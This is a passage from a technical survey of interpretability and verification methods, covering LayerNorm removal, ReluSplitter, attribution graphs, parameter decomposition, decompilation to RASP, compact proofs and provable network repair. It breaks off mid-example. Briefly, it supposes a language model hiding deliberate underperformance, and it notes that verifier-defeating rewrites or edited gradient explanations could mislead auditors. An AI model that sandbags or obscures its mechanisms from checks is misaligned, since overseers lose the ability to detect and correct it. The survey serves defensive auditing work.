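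Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced σ with a constant, its average over a batch of text. Replacing it everywhere at once ruined the model, so they converted one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned the model after each step. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, had already removed LayerNorm from the smallest GPT-2 model, and Baroni and colleagues removed it from all four sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

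The table shows each model's average cross-entropy loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token, where lower is better. The Pile is a large and varied text collection. The filtered version leaves out sequences containing tokens that do not occur in OpenWebText, the collection used for fine-tuning.

| Model | Filtered Pile, original | Filtered Pile, no LayerNorm | Full Pile, original | Full Pile, no LayerNorm |
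|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.79 | 2.88 | 2.85 | 2.89 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.54 | 2.64 | 2.52 | 2.66 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.53 | 2.75 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.37 | 2.40 | 2.44 | 130.22 |

On the filtered text, the losses rose by no more than 0.1. Removing LayerNorm also made direct logit attribution more accurate. This method estimates how much each part of a model contributes directly to a prediction, treating σ as fixed. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, its average error fell from 49% in the original model to zero without LayerNorm. Attribution patching, another approximate method, did not become significantly more accurate.

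The loss of 130 for GPT-2 XL comes from very few sequences, on which the altered model was extremely overconfident. The altered model's median loss on the full Pile was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. A rewrite that only approximately preserves a model's function can therefore look almost perfect on typical text but fail badly on rare inputs, where a hidden behaviour is also most likely to appear.

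The altered model can also lack mechanisms that the original has. Earlier research had identified neurons in GPT-2 that seemed to regulate the model's confidence through LayerNorm, and Baroni and colleagues found these neurons inactive in the new models. They recommend caution in using the new models as stand-ins for the originals. A proof about a new model would not guarantee anything about the original without a proven limit on how far the two models' outputs can differ.

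### Equivalent networks that are harder to verify

Even an exact rewrite can make a network much harder to analyse. ReluSplitter, which Li and Nguyen introduced in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), does this deliberately to test verifiers. It usually takes a neuron that is always active, which a verifier can handle without splitting into cases, and replaces it with unstable neurons.

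In their example, a neuron computes ReLU(z), where z = x₁ + x₂ + 1 always lies between 3 and 7. ReluSplitter picks a number inside this range, such as 4.5, and computes

p = ReLU(z − 4.5)

q = ReLU(4.5 − z)

r = ReLU(p − q + 4.5).

If z is above 4.5, q is 0 and p − q + 4.5 equals z. If z is below 4.5, p is 0 and the result is again z. The new neurons therefore compute the same function as the old one, but z − 4.5 can be positive or negative, so p and q are both unstable. The example network now has four unstable neurons instead of two, so the number of possible cases rises from 4 to 16.

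The linear bounds also become less precise. When z is 4.5, both p and q are 0. But a verifier that bounds each ReLU separately does not account for p and q depending on the same z, so it allows p to be as high as 0.94 and the reconstructed z to be as high as 5.44.

Li and Nguyen tested the effect on problems that verifiers could originally solve within two minutes. On 41 problems with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN took 12.6 times as long on average after the rewrite. A few extreme cases raised this average, since the median increase was only 10% and the largest was almost 150-fold. Adding the same number of stable neurons increased the time by about 7%, so network size was not the main cause. On two sets of image classifiers, 55 rewritten problems timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. With a new limit of 20 minutes, the verifiers solved only 7 of them.

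The effect varied widely, and α,β-CROWN barely slowed down on the ACAS Xu aircraft controllers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) also points out that ReluSplitter varies only one source of difficulty and takes its correct answers from the original benchmark. Its rewritten problems are still useful for checking verifiers, because if a verifier gives different answers for two equivalent networks, one of them must be wrong. Li and Nguyen found no such contradictions, although the verifier nnenum crashed on some of the rewritten networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification competition included a ReluSplitter benchmark.

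Someone who wanted to avoid scrutiny could use the same trick to publish a network that behaves normally but defeats verifiers. Zhong and colleagues' reduction would not undo the trick, because it works on stable neurons and p and q are both unstable. A rule that replaces ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) with v would undo this particular trick. An equality saturation tool could also use the number of unstable neurons as its cost function, so that it chooses a graph that is easier to verify rather than faster to run. It could find such a graph only if its rules could derive it from the published one.

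## Finding learned computations in the weights

A network that deceives its users can have the same operators in the same order as one that does not, just as the small network had the same operators whether it computed exclusive-or or "or". For example, a language model might learn during training to do worse work on certain tasks without saying so. Training changes the weights but not the operators, so comparing the model's graphs from before and after training would show no difference.

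To look for such a behaviour in the model itself, researchers have to build a finer graph, with learned computations as its nodes.

### Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

A compiler can replace (x + 1) + 1 with x + 2 because the expression means the same thing whatever the rest of the program does. A neuron or a weight matrix, however, usually takes part in many behaviours. One proposed reason is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether the text is inside quotation marks.

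Two neurons, for example, can represent three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane:

feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−1/2, √3/2)

feature 3: (−1/2, −√3/2)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. If only feature 2 is present, the neurons hold (−1/2, √3/2). Feature 2 then reads as 1, and the other two features each have a sum of −1/2, which ReLU turns into 0. If features 1 and 2 are present together, each reads as 1/2 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as few features occur at the same time.

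The first neuron takes part in all three features, so no single feature explains its value or its weights. An analyst would have to find the three directions without knowing in advance how many there are.

Finding learned computations in the weights resembles decompiling a binary, which means reconstructing readable source code from machine code. A binary has lost its variable names and comments, but it was compiled from source that a person wrote, so a decompiler can look for the loops and functions that compilers usually produce. Nobody wrote source code for the computations a network learns in training, so there may be no short program to recover.

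### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how a language model reached one output on one prompt. It relies on transcoders, which substitute for the model's MLP blocks, the layers that process each token separately. A transcoder has far more features than the block has neurons, but only a few are active at a time, which makes each feature more likely to correspond to a recognisable concept.

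In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to its own layer and to every later one. If xₗ and yₗ are the input and output of the block in layer l, the transcoder computes

aₗ = σ(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ aₖ, summed over all layers k ≤ l.

The matrices E and D come from training on a large sample of the model's activity, σ sets all but the strongest features to zero, and ŷₗ approximates yₗ. To build the graph, researchers then do the following:

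1. They run the model on a prompt and replace each block's output with ŷₗ plus an error term, yₗ − ŷₗ, so the final output stays the same.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on this prompt. With the same features active, the model is now linear around the prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
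4. They discard weak connections, and people label and group the remaining features.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this procedure to Gemma-3-4b, a model that handles both images and text.

The error terms are the part that the graph leaves unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this part for Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model. The paper's transcoder had about 1.18 million features and used 360 of them per token. It left 27.1% of the variance in the blocks' outputs unexplained, compared with 32.2% for the usual training recipe, which used 452 per token. The middle layers were the hardest to explain. Giving every layer the same number of features left more than 40% unexplained in layers 15 to 19, and letting the number vary reduced this by less than two percentage points.

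The error terms also differ from prompt to prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the model with transcoders and error terms matches the original only on the input used to calculate those terms. Even on that input, the graph may wrongly predict the effect of changing part of the model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, therefore switches off single features in the original model and compares the effects with the graph's predictions.

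Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also can't show why an attention layer attended to one word and ignored another, only what information the layer moved. A hidden behaviour is difficult to trace mainly because someone first needs a prompt that triggers it.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves, so it can handle attention layers and MLP blocks in the same way. Early versions needed a lot of memory because each component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced memory use by splitting each weight matrix into simpler matrices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the method to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

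They write each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent and Δ is a small remainder. A subcomponent measures how strongly its input points along v and writes a proportional amount along u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

A second network learns to estimate how important each subcomponent is at each token. The aim is for few subcomponents to be important at each token, and for the output to stay the same when any combination of the others is fully or partly switched off.

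Testing every combination matters because components can cancel. Suppose one adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Switching off both has no effect, so both would look unimportant in a simpler test, even though switching off either one alone changes the output by 5. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues test random ones and also search for the most damaging ones. According to the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the AI Alignment Forum, this adversarial search seemed important for finding the right parts, which casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods.

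The decomposition ended with 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents switched on and the remainder Δ left out. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it performed equally well.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
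|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with the rest reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The important subcomponents alone thus perform about as well as the original model did after an eighth of its training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier result of 10% for a sparse dictionary that replaced one layer of GPT-4, but caution that the measure may not be comparable across models.

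An adversarial search for damaging combinations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents produces a larger error. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160, so some combinations can still destroy the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but an analyst who wants to rule out a hidden behaviour can't treat these subcomponents as harmless.

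### Training transformers with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

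They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that still performed well when every other node was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

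The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark the model writes. The main components have 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have understood this circuit without examples of the task.

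The circuit for nested lists detects nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list, which they had not tried, would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than good performance on the original examples, because the prediction came from the proposed mechanism.

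Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, sparser models are also less capable, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values, as a possible way to study existing models. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed the dense model's answer as expected, but a similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect.

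*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

### Turning a transformer into code

The two-step method in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to decompilation in the usual sense. RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

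The first step uses only the weights, multiplying the matrices along each path through the model to produce tables that relate tokens and positions directly. For example, a table can show how strongly "a" attends to "b". The resulting program computes the same function as the model, provided that each LayerNorm can be replaced with a linear operation, as Baroni and colleagues did in GPT-2. But the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model became one of 16,201,616 lines.

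The second step runs the model on sample inputs, removes the parts that make little difference and replaces learned tables with standard operations where possible. Both programs shrank to three lines.

Another short program checks brackets, written as "a" for opening and "b" for closing, nested at most four deep. In simplified notation, it is

```
share = average(token)   // fraction of a, b and the start marker so far
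score = f(share)         // a function still computed by a small network
allow = sigmoid(score)   // which symbols may come next
```

Tests of f showed that it allows "b" only when there have been more a's than b's, and the end of the string only when the counts are equal. It allows another "a" while fewer than four brackets are open. The code shows how the counting works, but the key function still had to be inferred from examples.

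Huang and colleagues trained models on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on longer ones. Some models handled the longer strings on eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, and these models could be decompiled. Models handled longer strings in 14 of 17 formal languages, and decompilation succeeded for nine of those 14. It failed for all the models that could not handle longer strings. Huang and colleagues suggest that such models rely on tangled heuristics and contain no short program to find. If so, decompilation will work best on behaviour that follows a simple general rule, and nobody knows how much of a large language model's behaviour does.

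They count a program as successful if it matches the model's predictions on at least 90% of random test inputs. This is reasonable for identifying the main algorithm, but the second step could remove a behaviour with a rare trigger without affecting the score.

Hayes, Li and Andreas apply a looser method to larger models in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026). They give a language model examples of where an attention head attends and prompt it to write Python programs that reproduce the pattern. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads in three models, including one with three billion parameters. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 16% in the best case. The programs describe where a head attends, but not what it does with the information.

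Of these procedures, only the first step of Huang and colleagues' method derives a readable form from the weights without running the model. In sparse models, the non-zero weights already form a graph that readers can inspect directly, though Gao and colleagues still used examples to find most circuits. The other methods depend on sample runs throughout, so their accuracy on a rare input is unknown unless the sample includes it.

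### Compact proofs

An explanation of a network can be tested by using it to prove something about every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on a model's accuracy. Each proof has two parts. One is a program C that takes the weights of a model M and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, written by people, that for any weights

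C(M) ≤ the average accuracy of M over all inputs.

Running C on a model then gives a proved bound for that model. Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by how much arithmetic C needs.

C can run the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation, or it can return 0% without doing anything. Understanding the network should allow something better than a simple compromise between these extremes. If the explanation is right, C can skip most cases and still return a high number. C has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

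The test case was a transformer with one attention head and no MLP block. It receives four integers from 0 to 63 and must return the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models, which were correct on 99.92% of inputs on average.

In one model, the attention head attends mostly to large numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers and the path that bypasses the head have little effect. The same description fits the other 150 models.

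The cubic proof, which requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of possible values, uses only part of this explanation. Suppose the input is 12, 40, 7, 25. The model produces its answer at the last position, so the proof checks simpler sequences that end in 25, have 40 as their maximum and contain at most one other value, either 12 or 7. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the model answers correctly on all these simpler sequences, it must also do so on the original. Many inputs share the same simpler sequences, so the proof has far fewer cases to check than the millions of possible inputs.

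Shorter proofs also bound parts of the model separately instead of checking every combination of three values. The table shows results for some of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried.

| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and bypass | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
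| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than trying every input and loses less than five percentage points. Going from cubic to sub-cubic reduces the arithmetic by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 more points.

Bounding parts separately loses the correlation between them, which is also why intervals were too wide. The averaging step in the last row recovers some of that correlation. Suppose one part contributes 10y and another contributes −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is never below −1, but adding their separate minimums, 0 and −11, gives a bound of −11. If C first moves the second part's average, −10y, into the first part, the two terms cancel, only z remains, and the bound is exactly −1. To know that this step would help, Gross and colleagues had to know which parts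 of the model varied with which inputs.

Among proofs of similar length, the bound was also tighter when the explanation fitted the model better. A compact proof can therefore test an explanation as well as guarantee something about a model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. It cites later studies by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that use the same approach.

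A bound on average accuracy may fail to rule out a backdoor, which can work through a single input. With a proved accuracy of 95.3%, the model might still be wrong on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. In Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross explains that the same proof strategies can give more weight to particular inputs or try to show that no bad input exists, but that the bounds may become much worse.

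### Why noise makes short proofs difficult

Trying every input takes about a minute and a half for four numbers. Gross told Filan that for 20 numbers it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. Larger models therefore need short proofs, and the main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise.

In the small model, a 64-by-64 table determines the attention from each number to every other number. One pattern, more attention to larger numbers, accounts for nearly all of the table and is about 620 times stronger than the next. The rest looks like noise and has little effect.

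The table is a product of several weight matrices. Multiplying them out and then bounding the noise works, but takes time that a shorter proof would need to save. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix first and bounding the errors separately. They knew of no reason the errors would cancel, so their proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy bound became trivial.

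The difference between the typical and worst-case error in a sum grows with the number of terms. If 10,000 terms are each off by 0.001 with random signs, the total error is usually around 0.1, but it could be as large as 10. Random errors tend to cancel, but there may be no short explanation of why a particular set of errors cancels. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks will often lack such an explanation.

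In the interview, Gross suggests fine-tuning the network until noise with no function is small enough to bound as one possible remedy. Noise from circuits that are useful elsewhere is harder to handle because it cannot simply be suppressed, so the network would have to arrange its features more systematically. Another project uses crosscoders, which are similar to cross-layer transcoders, to generate most of a proof automatically. The proof would still have to bound the crosscoder's error at every layer. Gross has found no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, but the published results here are for a one-layer model with one attention head.

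### Circuits with provable guarantees

A less ambitious goal is to prove that a circuit behaves like the whole network over some set of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with an ordinary neural network verifier. They build a larger graph that contains the original network and a copy in which every node outside the circuit has a fixed value. Both receive the same input x, and the verifier tries to prove that

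‖circuit(x) − network(x)‖ ≤ δ

for every x in a small region around chosen images. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one node at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the property.

They compared this with a version that checks only sample inputs. The table gives averages for 100 circuits per dataset. Circuit size is the number of neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and the number of convolutional filters for the other datasets.

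| Dataset | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the proved circuits held, by construction. They were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, so most of the sampled circuits were missing a few components that mattered for nearby inputs. The networks were small image classifiers, and the method only works on networks that its verifier can handle.

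Fixing the excluded nodes at zero is also somewhat arbitrary, since they may never all be zero in practice. Hadad and colleagues therefore give a second guarantee, which lets those nodes take any values that inputs from a chosen region produce. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead proves that a circuit for a concept such as "African crocodile" stays the same under limited changes to the set of example images.

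Even a circuit with such guarantees may not be the only mechanism for a behaviour. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, that combines the outputs of six components by exclusive-or (⊕) and always outputs x₂. One component computes x₂ by itself, so it is a complete circuit. Two others compute x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂, which combine to give x₂, so together they form a second circuit. This circuit needs both of its components and shares neither with the first.

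*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports the same problem in a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2, again on the task of choosing the right closing quotation mark or bracket. Circuits found from examples were repeatedly almost right. One circuit for brackets was correct on 255 of 256 new prompts, and the only circuit that got every new prompt right in the final test kept all 144 attention heads.

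Somani then made a proof possible by removing LayerNorm from the model, simplifying its attention and activation functions, and replacing a learned attention head with a short program. After some retraining of that head's remaining weights, a three-edge circuit chose the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Somani also proved that, for every prompt, the choice would survive any change of up to 0.01 in each number that the circuit passes to its output layer. This result required a proof because it covers every such change, whereas the answers on the 1,280 prompts could be checked directly.

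The proof applies to the altered model and the listed prompts. Somani found a counterexample outside the list and does not claim that the original model used the same three-edge circuit. Before installing any programs, Somani switched off the two attention heads the search had selected for quotation marks. The model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because other parts of the network could do the same job.

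## Editing a network to remove a behaviour

Removing a behaviour is a separate problem from finding a mechanism for it, because other parts of the network can take over, as they did in Somani's model. Removal also requires someone to specify which outputs must change, what they may become, and which must stay the same, information that a compiler pass does not need.

Let N(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ. Let C be the inputs whose outputs must change, Q(x) the acceptable outputs for each of them, and K the inputs to protect. The editor looks for new weights θ′ such that

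for every x in C, N(x; θ′) ∈ Q(x)

for every x in K, N(x; θ′) ≈ N(x; θ).

Most methods with a guarantee prove only the first line. Researchers then estimate the second by running the edited network on ordinary test data. *Drawdown* is the accuracy lost on that data. *Generalization* is the accuracy gained on inputs that resemble C but lie outside it.

### Repair as a linear program

The owner of the exclusive-or network wanted it to stop outputting 1 for (1, 0) but keep its other three outputs. This requires changing the first layer. A weight in that layer affects both the number that a neuron passes on and which inputs switch the neuron on. Because of the second effect, the output does not vary smoothly in proportion to the weight, and repairing even one layer is NP-hard in general.

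In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) keep two copies of the network's weights. The first copy never changes and determines which neurons are on. The second computes the neurons' values, and repair changes only this copy.

In the exclusive-or network, the first neuron is on for every input except (0, 0), and the second is on only for (1, 1). Let a, b and c be the changes to the first neuron's two weights and its constant, and d, e and f the changes to the second neuron's. The outputs are then

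```
(0, 0):  0
(1, 0):  1 + a + c
(0, 1):  1 + b + c
(1, 1):  a + b + c - 2(d + e + f)
```

The owner wants these to equal 0, 0, 1 and 0. The conditions are all linear in the unknowns, so a linear programming solver can find the values that satisfy them with the smallest total change. One such solution is a = −1 and d = −1/2, with the other unknowns equal to zero.

The same reasoning works for any single layer. If Δ is the vector of changes to the layer's weights, the output is exactly N(x) + JₓΔ, where Jₓ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to those weights. A requirement such as "the score for squirrel must exceed every other score" then becomes a set of linear inequalities in Δ. The solver either finds the smallest repair or proves that no repair to that layer exists.

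The two copies can make the output jump near a repaired input. At (1, 0), the new output is 0. At (1, 0.01), the first copy switches the second neuron on, the second copy gives that neuron the value −0.49, and the output is 0.99. The repair also changes the graph, since the network now needs both copies.

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, keep a single copy. They add constraints that fix whether each neuron is on or off at each listed input, normally as it was before the repair. The solution above happens to satisfy these constraints too, and the ordinary network becomes

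Out = max(0, x₂) − 2 · max(0, x₁/2 + x₂ − 1).

This gives 0 at (1, 0) and 0.01 at (1, 0.01). But it also makes an unrequested change, lowering the output at (0.5, 0.5) from 1 to 0.5. The extra constraints can exclude valid repairs, so a repair may exist even if the solver finds none.

### From listed inputs to whole regions

A guarantee that covers only a list of inputs is weak by itself, because a lookup table that stores the right answers would satisfy it. Tao and colleagues included such a table in their experiments, where it had no drawdown and no generalization.

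Repairing a network over a region of inputs is more useful than repairing it at single points, but harder. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the output must lie between 0 and 0.4 whenever the input is between 1.5 and 3. Repairing the network at the two end points gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4 there, but the output at 2 is 0.532 because a ReLU switches in between. Checking the corners of a region is enough only if the network is linear throughout it.

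Sotoudeh and Thakur calculate where the linear pieces meet and repair the corners of each piece, which is practical when the region is a line or a plane. Tao and colleagues first adjust the weights so that the whole region falls within one linear piece, then repair the region's corners. They applied this to an ACAS Xu aircraft controller that violated some of its safety properties. They divided its valid input space into 27,600 small regions and, in 102 seconds, produced a controller that provably satisfies all five properties that apply to it. The proof does not cover the quality of the controller's advice in other respects.

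A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, but a box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴. The method reached only 16 dimensions within its time limit of about five and a half hours. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) introduced PREPARED, which avoids corners by using bounds like a verifier's, but with the weights as unknowns. If an input x lies in [l, u] and the weight is w, then any number v with v ≥ lw and v ≥ uw is an upper bound on xw. Both conditions are linear in w, and the upper bound for ReLU has a similar form. In later layers, the bounds on the inputs are also unknown, so PREPARED keeps the weights there fixed and changes only the constants.

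On networks from the 2022 verification competition, PREPARED repaired all 423 cases in which a network violated a single property, each within 45 seconds. The best alternative, which alternated fine-tuning with verification, repaired 185, taking up to ten minutes each. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases. The competition provides no data for measuring the networks' accuracy, so the effect of the repairs on it is unknown.

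The table shows repairs for which the damage is known. Accuracy lost is given in percentage points and measured on ordinary test data. The regions are small boxes around images or around the numbers that represent a sentence.

| Method | Network | Parameters | Repaired | Accuracy lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | SqueezeNet, nine classes | 727,626 | 752 images | 5.3 | 8 min |
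| Sotoudeh and Thakur | Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines | 2.4 | 11 min |
| Tao and colleagues | ResNet152 | 60.2 million | 50 images | 1.33 | 49 min |
| Tao and colleagues | VGG19 | 143.7 million | 50 images | 0.72 | 61 min |
| Tao and Thakur | CIFAR-10 classifier | 17.2 million | 50 regions | 3.99 | 1.5 min |
| Tao and Thakur | TinyImageNet classifier | 51.9 million | 50 regions | 0.69 | 11 min |

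All of these repairs met their specifications. The SqueezeNet figure is for the layer whose repair did the least damage. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to repair ten layers. Seven could be repaired for all 752 images, two provably could not, and the attempt on the remaining layer ran out of time. Ordinary fine-tuning also corrected every image, but it lowered accuracy by 13 to 15 points and took over an hour.

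On the digit classifier, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings improved accuracy on foggy digits more than the provable repair did. The repair used 100 lines, each running from a clear digit to a foggy version of it, and guaranteed the right answer at every point on them. It raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 43 points. Fine-tuning raised it by 60 points in under two seconds and lowered accuracy on clear digits by 3.2 points, but with other settings it lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31 points. The provable method's advantages in this experiment were its guarantee and its reliability, and an owner who cared only about average performance might reasonably have preferred fine-tuning.

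A repair can also make a network harder to certify on other inputs. PREPARED reduced the TinyImageNet classifier's standard accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the share of test images for which a verifier could prove robustness fell from 20.5% to 16.8%.

### Provable edits to language models

Transformers are harder to repair in this way. Tao and colleagues' method relies on the straight parts of an activation function, but most transformers use GELU, which curves near zero. The method can push each neuron's input far enough from zero to reach a straight part, but this disturbs the rest of the network. In a small digit classifier with GELU, repairing one image lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, and repairing 100 images lowered it by 42 points.

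One solution is to restrict the edit to the last few layers. PREPARED did this with a 12-layer BERT sentiment classifier. It made the model provably robust around 66 sentences, 60 of which a verifier could certify before the edit, and accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52%. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) guarantees the right class for each image in a given set. *WARP* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for text classifiers by solving a convex quadratic program, which has linear constraints and penalises the square of the change.

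*FORGE* (2026) applies repair to language models. It edits only the final matrix, which turns the model's internal values into a score for each possible token. If those internal values stay fixed, the difference between two scores is linear in the matrix, so a solver can guarantee that one token scores higher than another at a chosen position and that the top choice stays the same at protected positions. But once the model writes a different token, the internal values at all later positions can change. *FORGE* therefore regenerates the whole sentence and keeps an edit only if a classifier rates the result as no more toxic than before, within a set tolerance. This second guarantee covers the prompts used in the repair and depends on the classifier's accuracy.

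Some specifications concern a model's reasons for an answer. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) presents ProGrad, which constrains a network's gradients. Many explanation methods use gradients to estimate how much each word influenced an output. Tao and Thakur edited a Llama model with one billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion so that these estimates matched those of larger models on 200 sentences. Every constraint held, and accuracy on a sentiment test changed from 60.6% to 59.6% for Llama and from 85.9% to 88.1% for Qwen. The guarantee covers only those 200 sentences. Tao and Thakur acknowledge that someone could use the same method to tamper with a model's explanations, so an auditor should not treat a reassuring gradient-based explanation as proof that a behaviour is gone.

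Few methods give a guarantee for inputs that nobody has listed. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROF, a method for removing discrimination between individuals. PROF uses interval bounds to make a network give consistent answers across a set of related inputs. Its repairs extended to as much as 93.16% of the input space.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) comes closest to the full specification, with guarantees that an edit has removed one skill and preserved another. Its exact proofs cover every input sequence, which limits them to tiny transformers. For a model of width 8 with one attention head, checking one claim about all six-token sequences took 40 seconds, or 230 seconds when the proof also allowed for small disturbances to the embeddings. At eight tokens, the bounds became too loose. A model of width 16 with two heads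 exceeded the time limit.

Testing is an obstacle as well as size. A program can decide whether a toy model's output shows the skill, but *Certified Mechanistic Edits* points out that no such test exists for harmful capabilities in frontier models. People disagree about what counts as harmful, and the question is undecidable in general.

### Erasing a concept from internal values

Concept erasure uses a label, such as the gender of the person a sentence describes, instead of a list of inputs. It aims to remove information about the label from the values inside a network. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for doing this with the smallest average change to those values.

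Let x be the list of values at some layer, μ its mean, Σ its covariance matrix, and z the label. The covariance between x and z is Σ_xz. If Σ is invertible, the erased values are

r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ), where W = Σ^(−1/2).

W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions of WΣ_xz, in which the rescaled data is correlated with the label z. The formula subtracts this projection and undoes the rescaling. The result, r(x), has no covariance with z, so its mean is the same for every value of the label.

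In the example below, the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two points with label 0 are equally common.

```
label     before               after
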